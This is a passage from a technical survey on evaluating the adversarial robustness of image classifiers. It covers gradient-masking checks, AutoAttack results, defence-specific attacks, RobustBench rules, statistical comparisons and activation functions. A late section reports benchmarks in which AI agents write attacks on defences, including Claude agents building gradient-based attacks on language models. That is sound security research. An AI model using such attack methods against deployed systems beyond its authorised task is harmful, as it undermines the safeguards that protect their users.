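Adversarially trained networks can fail this check even when their scores are sound. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with no limit on the change against six published robust networks, and it failed on at least two of ten images for each. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. But one of the six is the Carmon network, which several groups have attacked in different ways with very similar results. Auto-PGD may therefore get stuck far from the original image but still search well near it. Failing the check is a reason to look further,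 but doesn't by itself show that the score is too high.

Doubling an attack's iterations shows whether the original run was too short. Pang and colleagues had tested their ensemble defence with 10 steps of PGD. Pintor and colleagues measured a robustness score of 48% with that attack and 0% with 100 steps. According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient attacks at an epsilon of 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, although one published case needed a million. A stable score doesn't show that the attack works, since an attack with a gradient of zero gives the same result for any number of iterations.

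Square Attack, which does not use gradients, tests for gradient masking. An attacker who can compute gradients can also do everything a gradient-free attacker can, so the gradient attack should do at least as well as Square Attack. If it does worse, masking may have inflated the robustness score. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image, because their average success rates can be similar even when the weaker attack broke many images that the stronger one did not.

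The same reasoning applies to transfer attacks, which perturb an image to fool one network and then use it against another. They should also succeed less often than the gradient attack.

If the large step in the last check beats Auto-PGD, the gradient is probably a poor guide to finding adversarial examples. In that case, the evaluator should change the loss and extend the random search before reporting a score.

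### Testing the checks on published networks

Croce and Hein's 2020 results show how well these comparisons work. They tested 28 CIFAR-10 networks at an epsilon of about 8/255, and for ten of them the published score was more than 10 points above AutoAttack's. The table shows which result would have revealed the overstatement to an evaluator who had run only Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

| Network | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Warning sign |
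|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, adversarially trained | 55.0% | 57.07% | 49.73% | 43.48% | Square Attack wins |
| Pang and colleagues, ordinary training | 31.4% | 89.48% | 35.82% | 0.00% | Square Attack wins |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 39.99% | 20.44% | 18.50% | Square Attack wins |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6% | 64.42% | 59.12% | 36.64% | Square Attack and the 2ε step win |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 66.88% | 36.45% | Square Attack and the 2ε step win |
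| Wang and Zhang, second network | 66.9% | 69.62% | 66.77% | 26.93% | Square Attack and the 2ε step win |
| Wang and Zhang, first network | 58.6% | 59.09% | 64.22% | 29.35% | The 2ε step wins |
| Kim and Wang | 57.23% | 56.64% | 61.30% | 34.22% | The 2ε step wins |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32% | 8.16% | 33.91% | 0.28% | Auto-PGD is far below the published score |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.5% | 2.06% | 71.43% | 0.26% | Auto-PGD is far below the published score |

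Square Attack's results suggest that the robustness score is overstated for six of the ten networks, and results with the large step suggest the same for two more. The last two networks need no comparison, because Auto-PGD with cross-entropy already gives a score within 8 points of AutoAttack's.

Among the other 18 networks, only the one by Atzmon and colleagues sets off an alarm, with 79.67% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss and 47.99% under Square Attack. Its published score of 43.17% was only 3 points too high, but the alarm is still correct because the cross-entropy run overstated the network's robustness.

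The checks would probably work less well on new defences, because Croce and Hein noticed the large-step pattern on these same networks, and designers can now tune a defence until it passes them.

### A discontinuous network: k-winners-take-all

The network by Xiao and colleagues in the table uses the k-winners-take-all activation function, which keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and a layer produces 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.10, the function outputs 0.90, 0.70, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.71, the output becomes 0.90, 0, 0.71 and 0. Two of the four values have jumped by about 0.7, and the jumps grow through later layers.

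Xiao and colleagues chose this function to make gradients useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the network's margin as they moved away from an image in a random direction. The margin stayed roughly constant over a very short distance, then jumped to a new value, and did this many times within a change of 0.1%. The gradient is accurate on each small plateau but contains no information about the next jump.

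| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| Original evaluation | 52.4% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack, one run of 5,000 iterations | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, ten runs of 10,000 iterations, 500 images | 8.0% |

The first check would have missed the problem because the gradients aren't zero. The fifth would also have missed it because, with cross-entropy, PGD with a step of 2ε did not beat Auto-PGD by more than 0.1 points on this network.

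The fourth check clearly detects the overstatement, because Square Attack leaves accuracy 12 points lower than the best gradient attack does. Xiao and colleagues' only gradient-free test was a transfer attack from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest option. Tramèr and colleagues reply that two copies trained from different starting weights can differ greatly internally, and that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

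The second check would also have helped, because in Pintor and colleagues' test the original PGD attack failed on four of ten images even with no limit on how much it could change them.

They also describe a cheaper test that suits this defence. It adds 100 tiny random changes to an image, each of length at most 0.001, and measures how much the loss varies:

V = (1/100) · Σᵢ |L₀ − Lᵢ| / L₀

Here L₀ is the loss on the original image and Lᵢ the loss on the i-th changed copy. A value of 0.1 or more indicates that the loss is too jagged or too random for a single gradient to be useful. The k-winners-take-all network had values above 0.1 on all ten images tested.

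An attack can overcome the jumps by averaging over them. At every step, Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around the current image from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255. After 100 steps, they reduced robust accuracy to 0.16% on an adversarially trained network for which Xiao and colleagues claimed 50.0%. The attack evaluates at least 2 million perturbed images for each test image, about 200 times the maximum number of passes AutoAttack uses. The defence also cancelled the benefit of adversarial training, which would have given the same network substantial robustness if it had used an ordinary activation function.

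### Whether the path of an attack predicts robustness

When Tramèr and colleagues ran 400 steps of PGD on the k-winners-take-all network, the cross-entropy fluctuated widely, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (August 2026) tests whether records of an attack's progress, such as these loss values, can measure robustness more generally.

The study trains a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. It compares a version with ordinary training to two with adversarial training, one at an epsilon of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. For each network, it runs 20 steps of PGD from one random start on 3,000 correctly classified images. It records the loss at each step, the step at which the prediction first changes, and the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 if they point the same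 way and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Training | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 | Gradient similarity at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 72.98% | 8.35% | 0.758 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 75.26% | 68.24% | 0.198 |

The loss curves of these two networks are nearly the same, with average final values of 0.388 and 0.440. The study concludes that loss curves don't reliably indicate robustness, since robust accuracy differs by 60 points at an epsilon of 0.2. However, the curves come from attacks at an epsilon of 0.1, where robust accuracy differs by only 2.3 points, so one would expect them to be similar even if loss curves predicted robustness well.

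The result for gradient similarity is more convincing, because the two networks differ greatly on this measure but are almost equally robust at the epsilon used. Smooth, consistent gradients are therefore not a sign of a more robust network.

In the study, the step of first failure separates the networks best. This is partly true by definition, because robust accuracy counts the images that never fail during the run. None of the three measures has been shown to help predict robustness once the score is known, and the evidence covers only one small architecture. The recorded path is still useful for debugging an attack, as it was for k-winners-take-all.

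### When the evaluator has to design the attack

AutoAttack uses the same losses for every network. These losses can be wrong for a defence that does more than classify, such as one that also tries to detect adversarial examples.

Tramèr and colleagues examined a detector by Roth and colleagues that measures how random noise added to the input changes the logits. It compares the predicted class's lead over each other class without noise to its average lead with noise, and rejects the image if the lead shrinks too much.

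Suppose noise reduces an ordinary photograph's lead by 0.5, from 5.0 to 4.5. PGD maximises the loss and often produces a wrong prediction with a very large lead, which might fall from 20 to 12 under noise. An attack that stops at the decision boundary might produce a lead of only 0.1, and noise could push the image back across the boundary, to a lead of −3. These drops of 8 and 3.1 are both much larger than 0.5, so the detector rejects both images. AutoAttack contains both kinds of attack, and neither is designed to imitate an ordinary image.

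Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose an unaltered image xₜ from another class and made the network's logits match it:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

The perturbed image then gets a wrong label, with an ordinary lead over the other labels. Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at an epsilon of 8/255. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the objective over the noise, the detection rate fell to zero.

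Other defences contain a step that blocks the gradient without changing what the network predicts. One of the thirteen defences in Tramèr and colleagues' study applied log(exp(y)) to its outputs, which mathematically returns y but makes the computed gradients unstable. An evaluator who reads the code can delete the step and attack the network without it.

Pintor and colleagues compared Auto-PGD with repaired attacks on several defences that need this kind of attention. The scores are for 100 images each.

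| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the input | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Random transformations of the input | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Rejection class by Sotgiu and colleagues | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Auto-PGD can't compute gradients through JPEG compression, so Pintor and colleagues ran it on the undefended network and tested the resulting images on the defended one. The repaired attack instead computed gradients as if the compression left the image unchanged. On the last defence, the DLR loss did poorly because nearly equal class scores made its denominator extremely small. This comparison included neither FAB nor Square Attack, so the full AutoAttack might have done better.

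A more recent example is diffusion-based purification, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it before classification, using a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise). The attacker has to compute gradients through the whole random cleaning process. Talluri (2026) reports in *Auto-ART* that Kassis and colleagues did this correctly in 2025 and that the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. Earlier evaluations had used faulty gradients and judged each image on a single random cleaning. A second group independently confirmed the result. Talluri's survey is a secondary source and is not always accurate. For example, it describes falls of more than 10 points as typical of Croce and Hein's results, but they occurred on 13 of 49 networks.

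Talluri also cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It targets networks where one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than the other, so that a gradient attack follows the larger term and neglects the smaller.

An evaluator needs a defence-specific attack whenever one of the five checks fails, or when a defence adds randomness, a detector, a component without useful gradients or its own optimisation at prediction time. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest possible attack on the complete defence and adding complexity only if that fails. The loss should be consistent, meaning that a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. Their successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques.

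Ordinary adversarial training has a much better record. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as still robust against defence-specific attacks, though it scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against changes outside the threat model used in training. If a network uses only this defence and has no unusual components, AutoAttack plus the five checks is usually enough.

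### How RobustBench handles doubtful scores

RobustBench avoids many of these problems by restricting which networks it accepts. A network must in general have nonzero gradients with respect to its input, give the same output every time for the same image, and make predictions without running an optimisation loop. The maintainers argue that defences which break these rules, except those with provable guarantees, often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

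These rules would exclude random input transformations and diffusion-based purification, but not the k-winners-take-all network, which is deterministic and has nonzero gradients. RobustBench therefore also marks a score as potentially unreliable if Square Attack gives a lower robust accuracy than each of the three gradient attacks in AutoAttack.

This rule would mark only k-winners-take-all among the 28 CIFAR-10 networks from 2020. On the other networks with inflated scores, targeted DLR or FAB had already found adversarial examples that Auto-PGD with cross-entropy missed, so AutoAttack's score did not need a warning.

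The mark doesn't always mean that the score is far off. Eight of the nine MNIST networks in Croce and Hein's tests would receive it, including the certified network from the first section, whose AutoAttack score can be at most 0.64 points too high. An overstated score can also go unmarked because, as Pintor and colleagues point out, a random search may be too weak to beat a failing gradient attack.

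RobustBench's maintainers also accept results from outside attacks, particularly for marked networks. A copy of the ranking in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, lists the best known robust accuracy in a column beside the AutoAttack score. Anyone citing a network from the ranking should use the best known figure.

### Automating the checks and the attacks

Pintor and colleagues turned their checks into a program that monitors an attack and suggests a repair. Besides testing gradients, noise and unlimited changes, it looks for three faults in the attack's run:

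- The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that the network classifies correctly. The PGD versions in four popular libraries had this fault, and it affected 23% of the images in the original attack on k-winners-take-all.
- The best loss was still improving at the end, with more than 1% of the total gain in the last ten iterations.
- The image fooled a substitute network but not the real one.

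The program can add iterations or averaging with little human help. When the loss is unsuitable, it can only report the problem, and a person has to find a better loss.

Talluri's *Auto-ART* framework screens networks before running slower attacks. One of its measures, based on how well a network separates the classes internally, takes about a thirtieth as long as PGD and ranks networks much as AutoAttack does, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81. Talluri reports that 92% of the framework's warnings about gradient masking were correct, but that figure doesn't show how many masked networks it missed.

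Another approach is to search over attack designs. Yao and colleagues built a system that tries many combinations of attacks, settings and losses on each defence. According to Pintor and colleagues, it outperforms AutoAttack by some margin but needs much more computation. It can choose only among the components its designers supply, so it wouldn't find the logit-matching attack on Roth and colleagues' detector unless that loss was among them.

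AI agents can read a defence's code and write a new attack, so they don't have this limit. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models do this on 51 implementations of published defences. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must return perturbed images within a fixed epsilon. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. A program can check this whatever method the agent used.

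The best agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues split the task into four steps, and the table shows how many defences were left after each.

| Step completed | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence as a function from image to class scores | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step FGSM attack | 13 |
| Carry out a PGD attack | 11 |

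Most failures happened before any real attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions missing from that version. In one case the agent got past a non-differentiable step by inventing a gradient that had nothing to do with the defence. It never found a way to repair misleading gradients, which is the main skill in Tramèr and colleagues' work.

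The same agent broke 13 of 24 defences rewritten as clear teaching exercises, and an agent based on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18. Much of the difficulty therefore came from untidy research code.

These are the benchmark's published scores from March 2025. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so current agents would probably score much higher. *Claudini* (2026) gives some evidence from a neighbouring field, where Claude agents developed gradient-based attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did this mainly by recombining ideas from those methods.

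## Setting up a fair comparison between networks

Under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the CIFAR-10 network by Zhang and Xu has a robust accuracy of 71.40%, almost 10 points above the Carmon network's 61.74%. When Croce and Hein ran all of AutoAttack on the same two networks, Zhang and Xu's network scored 36.45%, 23 points below the Carmon network's 59.53%.

Each measured score is the true robust accuracy plus an overestimate, so for two networks A and B

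measured gap = true gap + (overestimate for A − overestimate for B)

An imperfect attack can still rank two networks correctly if its error is about the same on both. But compared with AutoAttack, the cross-entropy run overstated the Carmon network's score by 2.2 points and the other network's by 35.0.

Smaller reversals happen between ordinary adversarially trained networks. When the attack uses cross-entropy loss, a network that Wong and colleagues trained with a fast one-step method leads the network of Mądry and colleagues by 45.90% to 44.75%. Under AutoAttack, it trails by 43.21% to 44.04%. A lead of about a point under one loss is therefore weak evidence that a network is more robust, even if neither network shows signs of gradient masking.

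The ranking can also depend on the threat model. Scionis and colleagues found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the l2 ranking as epsilon changed. Evaluators should therefore choose epsilon before they see any scores and limit their conclusions to that value. The attack also shouldn't reduce most scores to nearly zero, because the ranking then means little. This happened in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compared many image classifiers, most without adversarial training. Switching from a simpler protocol to AutoAttack cut average robustness from 0.20 to 0.04, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.64.

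### What to hold fixed

According to *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026), a fair ranking requires the same task, norm, epsilon, attack settings, test images and scoring rule for every network. The networks may differ in architecture and training. Such a ranking shows which network is more robust but not why. To attribute the difference in robustness to a design choice, such as the activation function, the evaluator has to train networks that differ only in that choice.

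Entries in a public ranking seldom meet this condition. RobustBench entries differ in architecture, year and use of extra training data, and *VanillaBench* has to allow for these differences when it compares those entries with ordinary networks. Extra data alone can outweigh most design choices. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained the same WideResNet-28-10 with and without 500,000 additional images. Average robust accuracy over ten runs was 58.41% with the additional images and 50.80% without them.

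| Setting | What to keep the same | What to retune for each network |
|---|---|---|
| Training attack | Loss, epsilon, number of steps | The weight on robustness, if the method has one |
| Data | All images, including extra ones, and their augmentation | Nothing |
| Schedule | Rule for stopping, number of settings tried | Learning rate |
| Weight decay | Range of values tried | The value itself |
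| Parameter count | Total number of parameters | Width or depth, to reach that total |
| Test epsilon | Size in raw pixel values | Nothing |
| Input scaling | Pixel range that the attack works on | Nothing |

The training epsilon belongs on this list because it can differ from the test epsilon. Gowal and colleagues gained about one point of robust accuracy at a test epsilon of 8/255 by training at 9.6/255.

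### Settings that need retuning

Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, is a neglected setting that can matter a lot. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) listed the settings of 21 earlier methods and found three different values of weight decay, batch sizes from 32 to 256 and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs (passes through the training data). They then used each value of weight decay to train a WideResNet-34-10 and a version twice as wide. The table gives the networks' robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

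| Weight decay | WideResNet-34-10 | WideResNet-34-20 | Gain from width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 46.43% | 47.58% | 1.15 |
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 49.03% | 0.31 |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.26% | 1.07 |

Raising the weight decay from the lowest value to the highest adds more than 5.5 points to robust accuracy, about five times the largest gain from width. Someone who compared the narrow network at 0.0005 with the wide one at 0.0002 would conclude that extra width lowers robust accuracy by 3.2 points. Clean accuracy does not reveal this error, because the narrow network's stays between 85.9% and 86.1% at every weight decay.

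Using the same hyperparameter value for every network isn't always fair either. Pang and colleagues found that networks with four of the activation functions did much worse at a weight decay of 0.0005, so they trained those networks with a tenth of that value. With the same weight decay for every network, the comparison would partly have measured how well each activation function suited that value.

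Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found a case where retuning changes which network has the higher robust accuracy. They trained with TRADES, which adds a penalty to the loss for how far an attack can shift the network's output. A parameter λ sets the penalty's weight. The table shows the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-34 under 20 steps of PGD, averaged over three training runs.

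| λ | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54.45% | 54.18% |
| 12 | 55.61% | 55.98% |
| 18 | 55.43% | 56.43% |

At λ = 6, the value that the inventors of TRADES had tuned on smaller networks, the narrower network is more robust by 0.27 points. With the best λ for each, the wider one is more robust by 0.82. Wu and colleagues explain this by splitting robustness into two parts, classifying the unaltered image correctly and keeping the same prediction under attack. At λ = 6, the wider network did better on the first (84.90% against 84.44%) but worse on the second (67.25% against 68.27%). A larger λ corrected this imbalance.

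A fair comparison therefore gives each network the same search over settings, with the same candidate values and number of trials. The range of values also has to be wide enough to include each network's best one. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test with a version of ordinary adversarial training, the wider network did best at the largest weight they tried, so its true optimum may be higher. Such searches take a lot of computation. Trying six values of λ on the wider network took 192 GPU hours.

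The stopping point also matters, because robust accuracy often peaks during training and then declines. If both networks stop at the same epoch, one may be near its peak and the other well past it. Gowal and colleagues instead tracked robust accuracy on 1,024 images outside both the training and test sets, and kept the weights that scored best. Choosing the weights by their test score would inflate that score.

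### Epsilon and input scaling

Some papers use an epsilon of 0.031 and others use 8/255, which is about 0.0314. The difference is a tenth of a pixel level, and Croce and Hein list the two groups separately. In their results, the TRADES network's accuracy drops from 84.92% on unaltered images to 53.08% under attack at 0.031. That is an average of 4 points per level, so a tenth of a level corresponds to about 0.4 points, which is as large as some of the improvements that papers report.

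A mistake in input scaling can distort the comparison far more. Many networks first standardise the image by subtracting a mean from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the evaluator applies an epsilon of 8/255 after this step, the raw pixels can change by only 2/255. The evaluator can avoid this by treating standardisation as the network's first layer and letting the attack change the raw pixels.

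### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the images that a network might receive, so another sample would give a slightly different score. For a robust accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is

SE = √( p · (1 − p) / n )

The binomial standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about 0.5 percentage points on 10,000 images, 1.0 on 2,500 and 1.5 on 1,000. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so for a score of 60% on 1,000 images it runs from about 57% to 63%. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) compared the binomial formula with the variation from resampling the data in three classification tasks and found a reasonable match. The formula assumes that errors on different images are independent, so it understates the uncertainty if they are correlated.

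The standard error accounts only for random variation in which images were chosen. Adversarial examples that the attack missed cause a separate error, which always raises the score and doesn't shrink as the test set grows.

### Comparing results image by image

Suppose network A scores 60% and network B scores 59% on 10,000 images each. If the evaluator used different images for each network, the standard error of the gap would be

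√( SE_A² + SE_B² ) = 0.69 points

and a gap of 1.0 could easily be chance. If both networks faced the same images, a paired comparison is more precise. Images that survive on both networks, or on neither, contribute nothing to the gap. If b images survive only on A and c only on B, then

gap = (b − c) / n

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

With b = 500 and c = 400, the gap is still 1.0 point but its standard error is 0.30. The 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 1.6 points, so A is probably more robust at this epsilon, as measured by this attack. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired method for language models for the same reason. Two models tend to do badly on the same questions, so pairing gives a smaller standard error without requiring more data.

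The gain depends on how much the two networks agree. With b = 2,000 and c = 1,900, the gap is again 1.0 point, but the standard error is 0.62 and the interval includes zero. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the two robust accuracies alone, so evaluators should publish a list of the images each network still classifies correctly under attack.

### Variation between training runs

The paired comparison applies to two particular sets of weights. It doesn't show that one design is generally better, because retraining the same design with a new random seed gives a different network with a different score.

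Gowal and colleagues' ten runs had a spread of 0.23 points without extra data and 0.25 with it. Over five runs each, *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports a standard deviation of 0.28 points under AutoAttack, and *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports 0.18 under 100 steps of PGD. Results can vary more with faster training methods. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) found spreads of up to 0.68 points over three runs of one-step training. The attack's randomness matters much less. *RobustBench* (2020) repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four networks, and each network's scores were nearly identical.

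If a design's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the difference between single runs of two equally good designs has a standard deviation of 0.35 points and will exceed 0.7 points about one time in twenty. Averaging five runs of each design reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.16 points. Reporting only the best of ten runs would add about 0.4 points to the expected score without improving the design.

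Some of this variation comes from the finite test set rather than real differences in quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 copies of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and split the test set in half. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage was mostly specific to the images in the first half.

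If the same were true of adversarial training, the paired standard error would already cover most of the variation between runs, and adding the two would count that variation twice. But Jordan studied only ordinary training, and adversarial training runs may also differ in when their robust accuracy peaks, which would be a real difference in quality. An evaluator with several runs can check this by repeating the split-half test under attack. With few runs, it is safer to compare the averages of at least three to five runs per design and report their spread. Bouthillier and colleagues also advise repeating the search for settings, which in their tests caused about as much variation as the random initial weights.

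### What a reduced protocol can decide

Repeated training leaves less computation for the attacks, so some researchers shorten the evaluation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) tests networks on 25% of the CIFAR images, uses 40 steps of Auto-PGD instead of 100, and leaves out FAB. The resulting scores are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's.

Wang replaces the last layer of published robust networks with one that measures an image's distance to a typical example of each class. Robust accuracy rises by 1.6 to 5.6 points on four CIFAR-10 networks and by 0.4 to 1.8 points on three CIFAR-100 networks. If each pair of networks disagreed on 9% of the 2,500 images, as in the first paired example, the standard error of the gap would be 0.6 points. The CIFAR-10 gains would be too large to be sampling error, but the two smallest CIFAR-100 gains, 0.4 and 0.8 points, could be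 due to chance.

Wang argues that the extra half point doesn't affect the comparison because every network faces the same settings. But the same settings don't guarantee the same overestimate, as Zhang and Xu's network shows. This is a serious concern for the new layer because it relies on hard class decisions, and a tiny change to the image can flip them and make the output jump. Wang acknowledges the problem, tests the real network on images made by attacking two smoother substitutes, and also runs Square Attack on it directly. These precautions are sensible, but images perturbed to fool a substitute usually work less well than a direct attack. The attack probably overstates the modified network's robustness by more than the original's, so even the 5.6-point gain may be partly due to the attack failing.

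Two other differences make the gains harder to interpret. The modified networks received one or two more epochs of adversarial training than the originals. The extra training probably isn't the main cause of the gains, since an ImageNet control that kept a conventional final layer in the new module scored 3.0 points below the original network. The new layer also computes its typical examples partly from the other images in the batch, so the results for different images aren't independent and the standard error may be too small.

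A reduced protocol is more reliable for rejecting a network that already scores several points below an established network's AutoAttack result on the same images, since further attacks can only lower its score. The protocol can also rank two conventional adversarially trained networks whose scores differ by several points. It can't show which network is more robust when the scores differ by less than a point, or when only one network has a discontinuous component.

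When computation is limited, reducing the number of images is better than reducing the number of steps or attacks. Using a random quarter of the test set doubles the standard error, which the evaluator can calculate and report. Using a weaker attack overestimates robustness by an unknown amount and may favour one of the networks.

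## Comparing activation functions

Activation functions are among the easier design choices to compare fairly, because a developer can replace one with another without changing the rest of the network. Published comparisons still disagree. In CIFAR-10 tests with AutoAttack, the smooth function SiLU has scored from 4.2 points below the standard ReLU to 2.2 points above it, depending on the network, the data and the training method.

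A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies the activation function to the total. Without this step, a stack of layers would collapse into a single linear one. The four functions that appear most often in robustness studies are

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ)

SiLU(x) = x · sigmoid(x)

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

Here sigmoid(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Some papers call SiLU "Swish".

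| Function | Output at −1 | Output at 1 | Slope at −0.1 | Slope at 0.1 | Largest second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | infinite, in effect |
| Softplus | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| SiLU | −0.27 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| GELU | −0.16 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The three smooth functions are almost the same as ReLU except near zero, where their slopes change gradually while ReLU's jumps from 0 to 1. The second derivative measures how fast the slope changes, and robustness papers often call its largest value the function's curvature.

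### How smoothness can change the score

A smoother activation function can raise or lower a network's measured robust accuracy. When an evaluator attacks the trained network, smoother gradients may help the attack find adversarial examples it would otherwise miss, which lowers the measured accuracy without making the network less robust. During adversarial training, smoother gradients may help the attack produce harder training images and may also improve the weight updates, both of which make the network more robust.

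In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), Xie, Tan and colleagues separated these effects by changing only the backward pass. The network always computed its output with ReLU, but for some gradients they replaced ReLU's slope with that of a sharper softplus, (1/a) · log(1 + e^(ax)) with a = 10. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one-step PGD at an epsilon of 4/255 and tested it with 200-step PGD.

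| Where training used the smooth slope | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| In the attack on the training images | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| In the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| In both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four networks use ordinary ReLU at test time, so smoothness can't have made the final attack stronger against one than another. The gains come from training, and better weight updates contributed more to them than harder training images did.

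Using a smooth slope in the attack made less difference to test results for robust networks. Xie and colleagues attacked two trained ReLU networks with single-step PGD, first using ReLU's own slope and then the smooth one. The smooth slope lowered accuracy from 16.9% to 12.9% on a network with ordinary training, but only from 48.7% to 48.0% on an adversarially trained one. A one-step attack depends entirely on one gradient, so the difference is probably even smaller for 100 iterations of Auto-PGD, which can correct a poor step later. ReLU's kink is also much milder than the jumps in k-winners-take-all, because ReLU's output is continuous and its slope is correct everywhere except at zero.

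### The large gain on ImageNet

When Xie and colleagues replaced ReLU in both the forward and backward passes, robust accuracy rose further, to 38.7% with the sharper softplus and 42.3% with SiLU. The gain with SiLU did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images, which was 69.7%.

SiLU also differs from ReLU in giving nonzero outputs for negative inputs. To rule this out as the cause, the paper introduces a function that is zero for negative inputs, like ReLU, but bends smoothly upwards from zero. It reached 40.3%.

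A second control instead added a kink to a smooth function. ELU returns x for positive inputs and α(eˣ − 1) for negative ones. At α = 1 the two pieces meet with the same slope, and robust accuracy was 41.1%. At α = 2 the slope jumps from 2 to 1 at zero, and robust accuracy fell by 7.9 points. A related function, CELU, also levels off at −2 when α = 2 but has no kink. With CELU, robust accuracy fell by only 0.5 points.

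These controls are good evidence that kinks hurt this kind of training, but one-step training depends unusually heavily on gradient quality. Training the ReLU network with two attack steps instead of one raised its robust accuracy by 0.6 points, which suggests that a stronger training attack makes up for part of ReLU's disadvantage. The final test used only fixed-step PGD, but accuracy had levelled off, falling from 42.7% with 50 steps to 42.3% with 200. A full AutoAttack would probably lower both networks' scores by different amounts, but it is unlikely to remove a 9.3-point gap between two conventional adversarially trained networks.

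The advantage only partly carried over to CIFAR-10, where Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with one-step PGD and tested it with AutoAttack. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU beat it by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did markedly worse than ReLU. Their error rates on the training images were also higher than ReLU's, by 4.1 and 10.6 points respectively, so SiLU's problem there was a poor fit to the training data, not a failure to generalise.

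### SiLU and ReLU with stronger training

Gowal and colleagues trained their WideResNet-28-10 with ten steps of PGD. They tested it with Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy and DLR losses, then with a targeted attack on the margin loss. SiLU raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.8 points without extra data and by 1.13 points with 500,000 extra images. Both gains are more than twice the expected standard deviation of the difference between two runs of the same design. The other smooth functions ranked differently in the two settings, so smoothness in general did not reliably help.

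Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) found in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* that extra data could reverse the result. They used six million synthetic images from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an epsilon of 0.031.

| Network and training | SiLU, no extra data | ReLU, no extra data | SiLU, extra data | ReLU, extra data |
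|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.0% | 48.5% | 53.7% | 56.2% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 46.78% | 44.58% | 54.07% | 53.67% |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD | 47.51% | 45.98% | 55.10% | 59.27% |
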